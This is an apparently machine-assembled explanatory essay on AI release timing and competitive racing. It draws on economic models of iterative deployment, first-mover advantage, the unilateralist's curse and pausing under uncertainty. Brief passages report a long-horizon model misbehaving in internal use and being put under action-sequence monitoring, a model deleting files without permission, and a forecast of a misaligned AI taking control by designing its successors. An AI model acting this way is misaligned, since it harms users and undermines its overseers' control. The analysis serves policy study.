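Frontier models fall between these cases, because laboratory tests catch some dangers and others appear only in use. Gans's assumption that learning grows in step with adoption also favours wide release. Suppose instead that adoption by a tenth of the economy would reveal a harm 80% of the time. In the permanent case with a 22% chance of harm, starting at that level has an expected value of 0.47, against 0.06 for the 44% adoption in the table. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* gives a similar condition for companies that adopt AI, where a pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of what the company learns from it exceeds its cost.

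Releasing a model to a limited group appeals to a developer for the same reason, if the group resembles later users. A few hundred trusted companies may discover that a model deletes files without permission, but they are unlikely to show how a criminal would use it.

### The case for learning by releasing

OpenAI calls its version of this argument iterative deployment. It releases systems in steps, watches how people use them, and applies the lessons to the next one. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive as a sudden jump from systems that solved toy problems to ones that changed the world. On that view, a developer could only practise for that moment, and should treat each earlier system with more caution than its abilities seemed to require. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems,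 each of which gives the developer evidence about the next and gives other people time to adjust.

Some of OpenAI's experience supports the idea that releasing a model can reveal problems that testing misses. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API in June 2020. About two years later, it reported that misuse had often taken different forms from those it had feared most, and that use of the model had exposed weaknesses in its tests. More testing for the misuses it feared would not have revealed these problems.

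OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited use by staff, it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment. The case does support learning from use, but the company learned these lessons before any customer had the model. A developer can look for failures of this kind through a few weeks of monitored internal use while it delays release.

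OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the company's initial refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019 as a product of the old, cautious view. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting that history (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019 and used the time between releases to check for problems, which looks a lot like iterative deployment.

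The argument about sudden jumps depends on what the developer does while the public waits. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the forecasters behind the scenario "AI 2027", warns that if a company holds back a model but uses it to build better ones, the gap between the company's models and those the public has seen keeps growing. Outsiders then have less time to understand and respond to each new ability. The post mainly addresses the risk of an AI taking control from people, and it argues that the decisive mistake would be letting a model with the wrong goals design its successors. Delaying public release would not prevent this, because it would happen inside the company. The post therefore advises against delay unless the company also slows development and internal use.

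The advice is tentative, and it is weaker for deliberate misuse. According to the post, delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over one to five years, and is likely to be bad in the long run. Public release also gives other developers a better tool for their own AI research, which is perhaps the biggest argument against it, according to the post. A developer worried about biological weapons next month and one worried about losing control of its systems in three years could both accept this analysis and make opposite decisions.

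### Harms that give no warning

Iterative deployment works best when small, visible harms come before large ones. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice will do so thousands of times, so the developer can see the complaints and correct it. But someone using a model to prepare a biological attack would try to hide it, and the developer may have no clear evidence of the misuse until the attack happens.

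When a harm is rare, a period without it is weak evidence of safety. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a month without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of a future one from 20% to 19.93%. A developer that releases a stronger model after one uneventful month may have learned a lot about common harms, but it has learned almost nothing about the rare one. Releasing models in small steps also helps little if the next model comes out before the developer has learned from the last one, as happened when new models came out during the laboratory uplift trial.

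OpenAI accepts that the approach has limits and expects that some future models may carry risks that outweigh their benefits. For these, it suggests testing in secure settings, restricting access to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. In terms of Gans's model, these measures are meant to preserve the learning while making adoption smaller or easier to reverse.

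### Who loses while the developer waits

So far *c* has been a single number, but a delay does not affect everyone equally. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer deciding how widely to share an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. If the developer restricts access, well-resourced attackers look for substitutes, perhaps by stealing the weights, buying access through an intermediary or using a foreign model. Scattered defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, also look for substitutes but have fewer ways to get them.

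In Commey's baseline, attackers find an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. At those rates, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have one after a year. An open release at that point would give new access to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, so the restriction would be holding back a larger share of defenders.

This does not make release the better policy. Casual attackers would not have found a substitute, so they gain almost everything that release offers, and nobody can recall the weights. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to open weights with minimal restrictions, and finds that each is best for some values of the model's 13 inputs. How often each is best depends strongly on the range of values allowed for those inputs. The assumed rates are illustrations, and a developer would have to estimate its own.

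A delay can also reduce *L* if defenders use the time to protect their systems, even when the developer learns nothing new about the danger. *The Oracle's Gambit* notes that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before any public release of the model. If such work lowers the loss from 80 to 60, it is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2. This benefit depends on giving defenders access to the model during the delay.

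Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues most forcefully that delay does serious harm. He considers AI far more capable than people and judges its timing only by the interests of people already alive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. People who die during a delay never get the benefit, so for them waiting is irreversible too. The option-value argument for waiting assumes that whoever waits will still be alive to choose. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a short delay is a minor loss because the planner adds up output over an endless future, whoever receives it.

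Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends heavily on leaving out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction. It also depends on benefits that would save a vast number of lives. A developer deciding whether to hold back an improved coding assistant for six weeks can't claim benefits on that scale.

### When to take the pause

In many of the settings he tries, Bostrom favours developing a very capable system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also examines when to pause, comparing an early pause for safety research with an equally long one later, when the models are stronger.

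An early pause protects more models than a late one, because every model built afterward benefits from what researchers learned. A later pause can be better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and the early lessons would have gone out of date. Even then it may not be better, because the developer goes without the extra protection in the meantime and the pause itself carries a risk. The hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, rises with the capability of the developer's existing models and falls as its safety knowledge grows. A developer that pauses after building a very strong model therefore faces a higher hazard rate during the pause than if it had paused with a weaker one, unless it has learned enough in between to compensate.

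## Why does competition make the risky release more attractive?

With a rival close behind, a developer that delays can lose its place in the market as well as a few weeks' revenue. A developer that has fallen behind may gamble to catch up, and two that are level may both release early for fear of being second. Even if nobody cares about winning, the developer with the lowest estimate of a danger may end up deciding for everyone. A change that weakens one of these three effects can leave another untouched or make it stronger. In the models below, developers can see how far their rivals have got. Armstrong and colleagues (2016) and Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also model races in which progress is hidden.

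### Gambling to catch up

In the last round of a winner-take-all race, the laggard is two steps behind and the leader is about to take one sure step. If the laggard also takes one sure step, it finishes two behind and loses. If it instead accepts a one-in-four chance of moving four steps and a three-in-four chance of not moving, it still moves one step on average, but it wins a quarter of the time. Otherwise it finishes three behind, which is no worse than finishing two behind because the winner gets everything.

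The developer would take the gamble even at worse odds. A one-in-ten chance of advancing four steps gives an average of only 0.4 steps, but it gives the developer a 10% chance of winning, while taking the sure step gives it no chance.

The leader can gamble too. The table shows how often a laggard who gambles wins, assuming the two players' luck is independent and a coin toss settles ties.

| Leader's head start | Laggard wins if the leader takes the sure step | Laggard wins if the leader takes the same gamble | Better choice for the leader |
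|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 25% | 18.75% | Gamble |
| 3 steps | 12.5% | 18.75% | Sure step |
| 4 steps | 0% | 9.4% | Sure step |

A leader only two steps ahead cannot escape a rival's four-step leap by moving steadily, so it does better to try leaping too. A leader with a longer head start is safer taking the sure step.

Real races rarely have a known last round. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) models a race over infinitely many periods in which players choose between a low-variance and a high-variance technology. It gives conditions under which the leader picks the low-variance technology and the laggard the high-variance one. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, study a continuous-time game in which a single number records how far ahead the first player is. Each player constantly receives a payoff that rises with its position but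 has a ceiling and a floor. The players' choices affect how widely the lead swings but not its average. Patient players play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind.

A leading developer whose profits are near their maximum gains little from extending its lead and would lose a lot if the laggard caught up, while a laggard whose profits are near their minimum has little left to lose. Patience also matters, because an impatient developer cares mostly about its current profits, and the way these change with its position in the race may favour either the risky choice or the safer one.

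Cabral and Anderson also give a condition under which both players gamble while neither is far ahead, so that one of them soon becomes dominant. The general idea is that when the players are level and the lead moves in small steps, a gamble is worthwhile only if the average value of being one step ahead and one step behind is higher than the value of being level. If the players are alike, a leader and a laggard must therefore be worth more together than two level players. This can happen when firms with equal products have to cut prices, while a firm with a clearly better product can keep its price high.

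In these two models the laggard loses nothing on average by gambling. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) allows for a loss. Each player pays a running cost to stay in the race, and the current leader has a constant chance per unit of time of winning the whole prize. A player can progress steadily or take a risky route that may be slower or faster on average. The laggard takes the risky route however slow it is on average, and drops out if the gap grows too wide. If it stayed and played safe, the leader could do the same, the gap would never change, and the laggard would be paying to stay in a race it was certain to lose.

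The leader never takes a gamble that is no faster on average than the steady route. If the gamble is somewhat faster, the leader takes it only when the follower is close to giving up, to end the race. It gambles throughout only if the extra speed is large compared with the spread of outcomes. Under Liu's formula, the extra speed must exceed 0.22 standard deviations if money loses 10% of its value each year, the leader has a 30% chance of winning each year, and the expected prize per year is twice the running cost. This threshold rises to about 0.32 for a very large prize. A bigger prize therefore makes the leader more careful about gambling, but it also keeps the follower in the race, and gambling, even when the follower is further behind.

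A laggard may also want to differ from the leader because matching it preserves the gap. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms choosing between research paths, where firms on the same path succeed or fail together. The leader wants to copy the laggard to protect its lead, while the laggard wants to avoid the leader. In equilibrium (where neither firm can do better by changing its own choice), the laggard more often takes the slightly less promising path, so the gap tends to widen. Similarly, a company that matches a leader's three months of safety testing with three months of its own stays just as far behind. But when one path is much better than the other, both firms take it, so a laggard will not skip tests if skipping them would clearly ruin its product.

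#### What would make a laggard more careful

A prize for second place makes a laggard careful only if a failed gamble could lose it that prize. Suppose the winner gets 100 and the runner-up gets 30. In the two-step example, the sure step gives the laggard 30. If a failed gamble still leaves it in second place, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 30 = 47.5, so it gambles. In Liu's version with a prize for the loser, the follower also gambles for as long as it stays in the competition. But if a failure drives the laggard's customers away and leaves it with nothing, the gamble is worth only 25 and the sure step is better. Customers who leave after a safety failure can therefore make a laggard more careful, but a firm with hardly any customers has little to lose when they leave.

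When many firms compete, the appeal of a risky release depends on how many of them can succeed. According to *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, a contestant should choose riskier performance when fewer than half the contestants win, and safer performance when more than half do. Suppose a firm's new model will score 100 on average, and customers will buy only models that score at least 110. Raising the standard deviation from 10 to 20 raises the firm's chance of reaching 110 from 16% to 31%. If a score of 90 is enough, the same change lowers its chance from 84% to 69%. A market with room for most of the leading developers should therefore encourage less risk-taking than one with room for a single winner.

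Fast imitation also reduces the laggard's incentive to gamble on a risky release. If the laggard expects to copy the leader's methods within months and then compete on equal terms, waiting gives it a 50% chance of winning, while gambling gives it only 25%. But imitation also keeps the competitors close together, which may give both a reason to gamble.

Leaders do not always behave as these models predict. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites a finding by Taylor (2003) that leading mutual fund managers took more risk after an interim review of results, while trailing managers took less. However, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that laboratory players in an imitation AI race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

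An AI developer's gamble may be to release a strong AI model after a week of testing. The models of competition include only the effect on the firms' own positions. A gamble that is fair for the laggard can be very bad for the people a dangerous AI model would harm.

### Releasing before a rival does

A developer may release early even if it is level with its rival and dislikes risk, because customers tend to stay with the product they learned first. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models this. Two firms start developing a model at the same time, and each chooses when to release it. Quality *q* rises with development time *t*, quickly at first and then more slowly:

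*q*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*)

The harm to society from a release is (1 − *q*)², which falls as the model's quality *q* rises. The first firm to release gets a share α of the market, set at 70% in the main example, and the other gets the rest. Future income loses 10% of its value per unit of time. The time units are arbitrary, but a model reaches 63% of the highest possible quality after one unit.

A firm with no rival would release at 2.40, when the gain from further improvement no longer makes up for the delay. Suppose two firms agree to wait until then and split the market. Each would earn 0.36. But a firm that releases a moment earlier earns 0.50 and leaves its rival with 0.21, so the rival wants to release a moment before that, and so on back in time. The process stops when going first is worth no more than coming second. The release date *t*\* therefore satisfies

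e^(−0.1*t*\*) × *q*(*t*\*) × α = the most a follower can earn by releasing later with a share of 1 − α

Once the other firm has released, the follower has no one left to beat, so it does best by waiting until time 2.40. Solving the equation gives a first release at time 0.38, with quality at 0.32 instead of the 0.91 that a lone firm would reach. Each firm earns 0.21, and both would be better off if they could commit to waiting.

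A planner who counted the harm as well as the value to customers would release at 2.64, so in this example competition, rather than firms' disregard for harm, removes nearly all the delay the planner would want. This result depends on how much weight harm gets. If it counts ten times as much, the planner waits until 3.29, while the competing firm still releases at 0.38.

The size of the first mover's advantage has a large effect on the date.

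| Market share of the first to release | First release | Quality at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no advantage) | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| 55% | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Even a small advantage does much of the damage: a 55% share for the first mover cuts the development time by more than half.

Qi says that both firms release at 0.38, but they would then split the market and earn 0.15 each, and either could earn 0.21 by holding back. The payoffs fit better with one firm releasing early and the other late. This matters because Qi treats the cluster of leading models that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between 12 and 24 November 2025 as confirmation of simultaneous release. Such clusters could also come from companies buying similar hardware at similar times.

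The model also assumes that a better AI model is a safer one. This is reasonable for a chatbot's mistakes, which further work reduces, but it poorly describes an AI model's skill at attacking computer networks, which the same work may increase. For such dangers, "quality" has to mean the quality of the safeguards, and extra time helps only if the developer spends it on them.

#### Do shared markets, imitation and careful customers slow the race?

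As the table shows, the race would slow if two firms split the market almost equally regardless of which released first. In Qi's model, adding firms speeds it up, because the followers must divide the remaining share. If the first mover still takes 70%, the first release moves from 0.38 with two firms to 0.17 with three and 0.08 with five. How a new competitor affects release timing therefore depends on whether it takes customers from the first mover or from the followers.

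Fast imitation could lead firms to release either earlier or later. If customers can easily switch to a copy, being first is worth less and firms can wait. But if the leader expects a free copy to destroy its market by a certain date, it has reason to sell as much as possible before then. In Qi's version where a slower firm can publish its model's weights, that possibility makes the leader release sooner.

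Customers who value safety help, but only partly. Qi calculates that charging each firm for the full harm of its release would move the first release from 0.38 to 0.78, still far short of 2.64. Customers would have the same effect if they paid that much less for a harmful model. Careful customers make an early model less valuable to sell, but they do not remove the prize for being first. They may also not care about harm to other people. A firm also has little reason to consider the danger it creates for its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this as a cause of racing separate from the contest for the prize.

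A strong first-mover advantage also discourages developers from cautiously limiting a release before making it full. While access is limited, rivals can win the customers who are still waiting. Qi predicts that limited releases will get shorter and have fewer stages as the advantage grows.

### When the most optimistic developer decides

Even without commercial competition, developers may release too many models. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that having several developers who can each release a similar model without the others' agreement is enough to cause this, even if they all want only what is best for everyone.

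The release will happen if at least one developer thinks it is a good idea. If the release would do net harm, the developers that recognize this hold back their models, and the one that most overestimates the net benefit goes ahead. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

In the model, each developer's estimate is the true value plus a random error, and errors are as likely to be too high as too low. If a single developer has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful release for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* developers does so is

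*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

The fast path described earlier is worth more than the slow path only if the chance of disaster is below 10%. If the true chance is 15%, nobody should release. But if each developer's estimate of that chance has a standard deviation of five percentage points, which is precise for this field, a single developer still has a 16% chance of estimating it at below 10%.

| Developers able to release | Chance that at least one releases |
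|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

None of the five developers in this example is greedy, careless or biased. If the fear of coming second also made each of them accept a risk of up to 15%, the chance that at least one would release would be 97%.

The curse is milder for a hosted model than for open weights, which cannot be withdrawn once one optimistic developer releases them. The same problem affects a pause that works only if every developer joins, since any one of them can end it.

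#### Which remedies work here?

Sharing the prize does not reduce this effect, because the developers were not competing for a prize. Customers who value safety do little to reduce it, because every developer already values safety and the problem is estimating the danger. Fast imitation makes the problem worse, because each company that catches up can also release a model and its estimate of the danger might be too optimistic.

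A better remedy is for developers to combine their estimates. If the five developers in the example took a majority vote and kept to it, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 58% to 3%. Averaging their estimates would cut it to about 1%. Bostrom and colleagues point out that sharing information can be slow, can fail to produce agreement, and can be dangerous when the information is about a weapon. Developers may also disagree because they value the gains and harms differently, which more data won't resolve.

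A developer that cannot talk to the others can still allow for them by acting only when a project looks better than break-even by some margin. Bostrom and colleagues calculate this margin for the case where projects are as likely to be good as bad and their true values vary as much as the errors in developers' estimates. It is 0.54 standard deviations with two developers and a full standard deviation with four. Under the same assumptions, four developers in the example should each release only if they put the chance of disaster below 5%, rather than 10%.

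With the stricter rule, the chance that one of the four developers wrongly releases the model with a 15% danger falls from 50% to 9%. If the true danger is 5%, so that release is the right choice, there is still a 94% chance that at least one of them will release. But the rule works only if all four follow it, and a developer that follows it alone mostly gives up its own releases to less cautious rivals.

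The calculation also assumes that the developers err independently. If they all rely on the same flawed test, they will be wrong together. The chance of a wrong release then stays at 16% however many developers there are, so the curse disappears, but a vote or an average no longer corrects their errors.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the most serious objection themselves. People who acted against the judgement of their peers have often done good, and a rule of conformity might have stopped them. Many would cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, takes up this concession. In their own paper, Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that in the past other forces, such as deference to authority, restrained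 individuals so strongly that a bias towards acting alone may have been useful.

By that answer, the objection matters less for AI releases than for whistleblowing. Ellsberg took a great personal risk, whereas a developer that releases a model before its rivals can expect revenue and new customers. Because the developer is mostly under pressure to release, it has no strong habit of restraint for the optimist to correct.

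## What changes when a developer cannot see its rivals' progress or plans?

In the races described so far, each developer knows who is ahead and by how much. Real developers have to guess, because a rival rarely announces what it is training or whether it has decided to slow down.

### How well do developers know their rivals?

Outsiders' guesses are often wrong. On 27 January 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after investors realized that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had released a model close to the best American ones. Investors had clearly misjudged DeepSeek, but it is less clear what rival developers had thought.

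Better evidence came in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that such companies normally keep secret. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gave OpenAI's record on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Anthropic's chief science officer replied with Anthropic's loss curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the curve included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had on sale, so a rival that judged Anthropic by Fable 5.2 would have underestimated its progress. OpenAI's curve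 also ended with a stronger unreleased model.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people generally overestimate the computing power used to train Claude models. Most of those released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than other developers do, but this is also a guess, since Anthropic can't see their training data, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

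A developer's speed of progress is just as hard to judge from outside. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). But thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI forecaster who follows the field closely, had expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

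A rival's silence is hard to interpret too. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) models two firms developing a product in two stages, the first of which may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can announce it and collect a reward, but the announcement lets the other firm use the solution. In equilibrium, a firm announces an early success but hides a later one, hoping its rival is about to give up. A firm that has found nothing after a long time quits without telling anyone.

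Suppose the two firms each think there is a 50% chance that the first stage is possible, and that if it is, each has a 10% chance of solving it per month. After six months without a success, a firm that ignored its rival would put the chance that the stage is possible at 35%. If it knows that the rival would have announced a success, the rival's silence lowers that figure to 22%. If the rival has reason to hide a success, the firm can learn very little from its silence, because the rival may be stuck, may have quit or may be ahead.

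### Can better information make a race more dangerous?

A developer that could see its rival's progress might take more care if it had a long lead, or cut corners if its lead was short. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a simple model that includes both reactions.

Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

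Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Giving up a small amount of safety, *ε*, raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *εse*/*μ*. The cost is *ε* times 1/*n*, the chance that the team would have won anyway and now causes a disaster. The gain and the cost are equal when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, this gives *s* = 1, so both teams take every precaution and there is no disaster.

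If each team in the same example knows its own capability but not its rival's, it sets its safety at half its capability. Strong teams are careful because they expect to win, while weak ones take risks. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. At *e* = 1, the laggard loses nothing by taking risks and drops all its precautions, so the leader would fall behind if its safety exceeded its lead. A leader who is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster. The average risk over all possible pairs of teams is 42%.

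| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*μ*) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the formulas in the paper. The risk is highest with public information in the first two rows but not in the third. In the third row, the teams differ so little in skill that even the strongest possible team takes a one-in-three risk when it can't see its rival, so learning that the rival is far behind lowers the risk. Adding teams generally raises the risk. With five teams, the first-row risk would be 60% with no information and about 67% in the other two conditions.

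Armstrong and colleagues thought the first condition was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A developer that has tracked its own pretraining loss for years knows much more, so it is closer to the second condition, and the published curves move it towards the third.

### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If *k* is a side's capability minus its safety, the first side's chance of winning is

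*P* = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is, meaning how much a lead raises a side's chance of winning. A side that is 0.1 ahead has a 52% chance of winning when *m* = 1 and a 99% chance when *m* = 50.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. In a less decisive race, rivals who learn they are level gain little by cutting corners, while those who learn they are far apart still compete less. Whether AI developers should want to know more about each other therefore depends on how much a small lead is worth, which Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure. Developers who expect the first very powerful AI to settle everything would consider the race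 highly decisive. Decisiveness is probably lower in the ordinary market for AI models, where customers can switch suppliers.

They also consider races in which the loser's work can cause a disaster too. This is closer to AI, since the second developer usually releases its model as well. Each side then benefits less from its own care, because the other may cause a disaster anyway. When nobody knows any developer's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides add equally to the danger, each chooses 55% as much safety as when only the winner's work can cause a disaster.

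The historical examples in the paper illustrate the model but can't test it, since there is only one for each combination of circumstances. In 1957 the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles without proving that it had them. The US Air Force privately expected it to have hundreds as early as 1959, and the United States built quickly to catch up. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, was public proof of a small Soviet lead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979, and no race followed. The missile case is the most useful for AI developers because it shows a country racing to close a gap that did not exist.

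### When would two rivals stop?

In the models above, each side chooses once how careful to be. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, instead study when two firms will stop developing a dangerous technology. The paper starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but considered an enforceable agreement very hard to reach.

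Each firm's technology advances at a steady speed until the firm stops, and it cannot start again. Its profit *π* rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, there is a hazard rate *λ*, which depends on how advanced the leading technology is. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they go on earning from what they have built. Each firm's payoff is

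*U* = ∫ e^(−*rs* − Λ(*s*)) *π*(*s*) d*s*

Here *r* is the rate at which future money loses value, and Λ(*s*) is the total hazard up to time *s*. The exponential term discounts each future profit for the delay and the chance that a disaster comes first.

A firm that stops has a stream of profits worth *π*/*r*. If it goes on for another moment, its profits grow by a proportion *g*, but it risks losing the whole stream with probability *λ*. It should therefore stop once

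*g* ≤ *λ*

The size of the profits and the discount rate cancel out, so a rich firm stops at the same point as a poor one. But competition raises *g*. Suppose a better model would add 1% a month to a firm's profits, and customers won from an equally advanced rival would add another 2%. A firm whose market share did not depend on its technology would stop when the hazard reached 1% a month, but two competing firms may continue until it reaches 3%.

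Now suppose that profit growth is 3% a month and the hazard is 5%. Another month of work multiplies the firm's future profits by 1.03 and its chance of surviving to earn them by 0.95, so its expected profits fall by about 2%. They fall even if its rival stands still, which is the most favourable case for continuing. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both will stop immediately without any agreement. Either can stop first, knowing that the other will then face the same growth and hazard and stop too.

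#### A rival's stop that takes time to discover

Firms may find out late that a rival has stopped. Suppose also that this news takes 20 months to arrive on average, that a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits by 2% a month, and that money loses 2% of its value a month. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give these values, in months of current profit.

| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
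| Both firms stop now | 50 |
| The rival has stopped, and the firm continues until it finds out | 38.9 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival stops when it finds out | 25 |
| Both continue forever | 16.7 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 11.1 |

Stopping first is better than racing forever if the news takes less than 67 months on average. If it takes longer, both firms can end up racing forever. In that case a disaster is certain eventually, with a 45% chance of one in the first year.

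With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second. In the table, the firm that waits gets 38.9 instead of 25. If the news takes only a month, the advantage of stopping second shrinks to about 2.2, and each month that both hold out lowers each firm's payoff by about 2, so neither will hold out for long. A shorter delay also lowers the chance of a disaster after the first firm stops, because the other keeps working until it hears the news. That chance is 50% if the news takes 20 months on average and about 5% if it takes one.

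#### Doubts about whether a rival would ever stop

A firm may also fear that its rival will keep racing whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and a firm that acts on the payoffs above "rational". Let *p* be the chance that the rival is rational. With a 20-month delay, stopping first is worth 25*p* + 11.1(1 − *p*), which exceeds the 16.7 from racing forever only if *p* is above 40%.

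Two rational firms can stop together with somewhat less trust than they would need if one had to go first. Each must still resist continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Waiting for proof lowers a firm's value from 50 to 38.9 if the rival is rational, but raises it from 11.1 to 16.7 if the rival is crazy. Stopping at once is therefore better if *p*, the probability that the rival is rational, is above one third.

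When trust is below 33%, rational firms never stop in any equilibrium. Between 33% and 40%, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 40%, they may still stop together, and an endless race becomes less likely as trust grows. If both firms are rational, Fudenberg and Koh calculate that the probability of an endless race is at most 44% when trust is 50%, and under 3% when trust is 80%.

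Faster news does not always help, as the same calculation shows for other delays.

| Average delay | Trust below which rational firms always race | Trust at which they may race or stop together | Trust above which stopping first pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 27% | 27% to 61% | 61% |
| 20 months | 33% | 33% to 40% | 40% |
| 6 months | 22% | None | 22% |

At 30% trust, two firms could still stop together even if each took 36 months to learn whether the other had stopped. With a 20-month delay they could not, because each would lose less by waiting for proof. With a 6-month delay, stopping first would be worthwhile. A small improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse, even though a large one would help. The exact delays depend on rates chosen for illustration, including a hazard of 5% a month, which would be extraordinarily high in reality.

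#### From development to release

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard comes from developing the technology, not from using it. A developer that cancels a release but trains a stronger AI system in-house has not stopped, as they define it, and releasing a system it built months ago adds no hazard. Their model therefore fits the risk of losing control of an AI during its development better than the risk of customers misusing it.

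Misuse, particularly of open weights, can go on after development ends. For a danger that persists in this way, Fudenberg and Koh derive a different rule, in which firms stop when

*g* ≤ *λ*′ / (*r* + *λ*)

where *λ*′ is the speed at which the hazard is rising. Suppose the hazard rises by 0.1 percentage points a month and *r* is 2%. If the hazard is already 5% a month, the right-hand side is 1.4%, and a firm with 3% profit growth continues. If the hazard is only 1%, the right-hand side is 3.3%, and the same firm stops. Firms that already live with a high risk have less future to protect, so a further increase costs them less.

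The model also treats stopping as permanent, while a real company can restart its training runs. Fudenberg and Koh point out that the threat to restart could help rivals stop early or could prolong the race. More seriously, the model assumes that both firms know the hazard. A firm that honestly estimated it at 2% a month would continue at 3% growth, and its rival could not tell it from a crazy firm.

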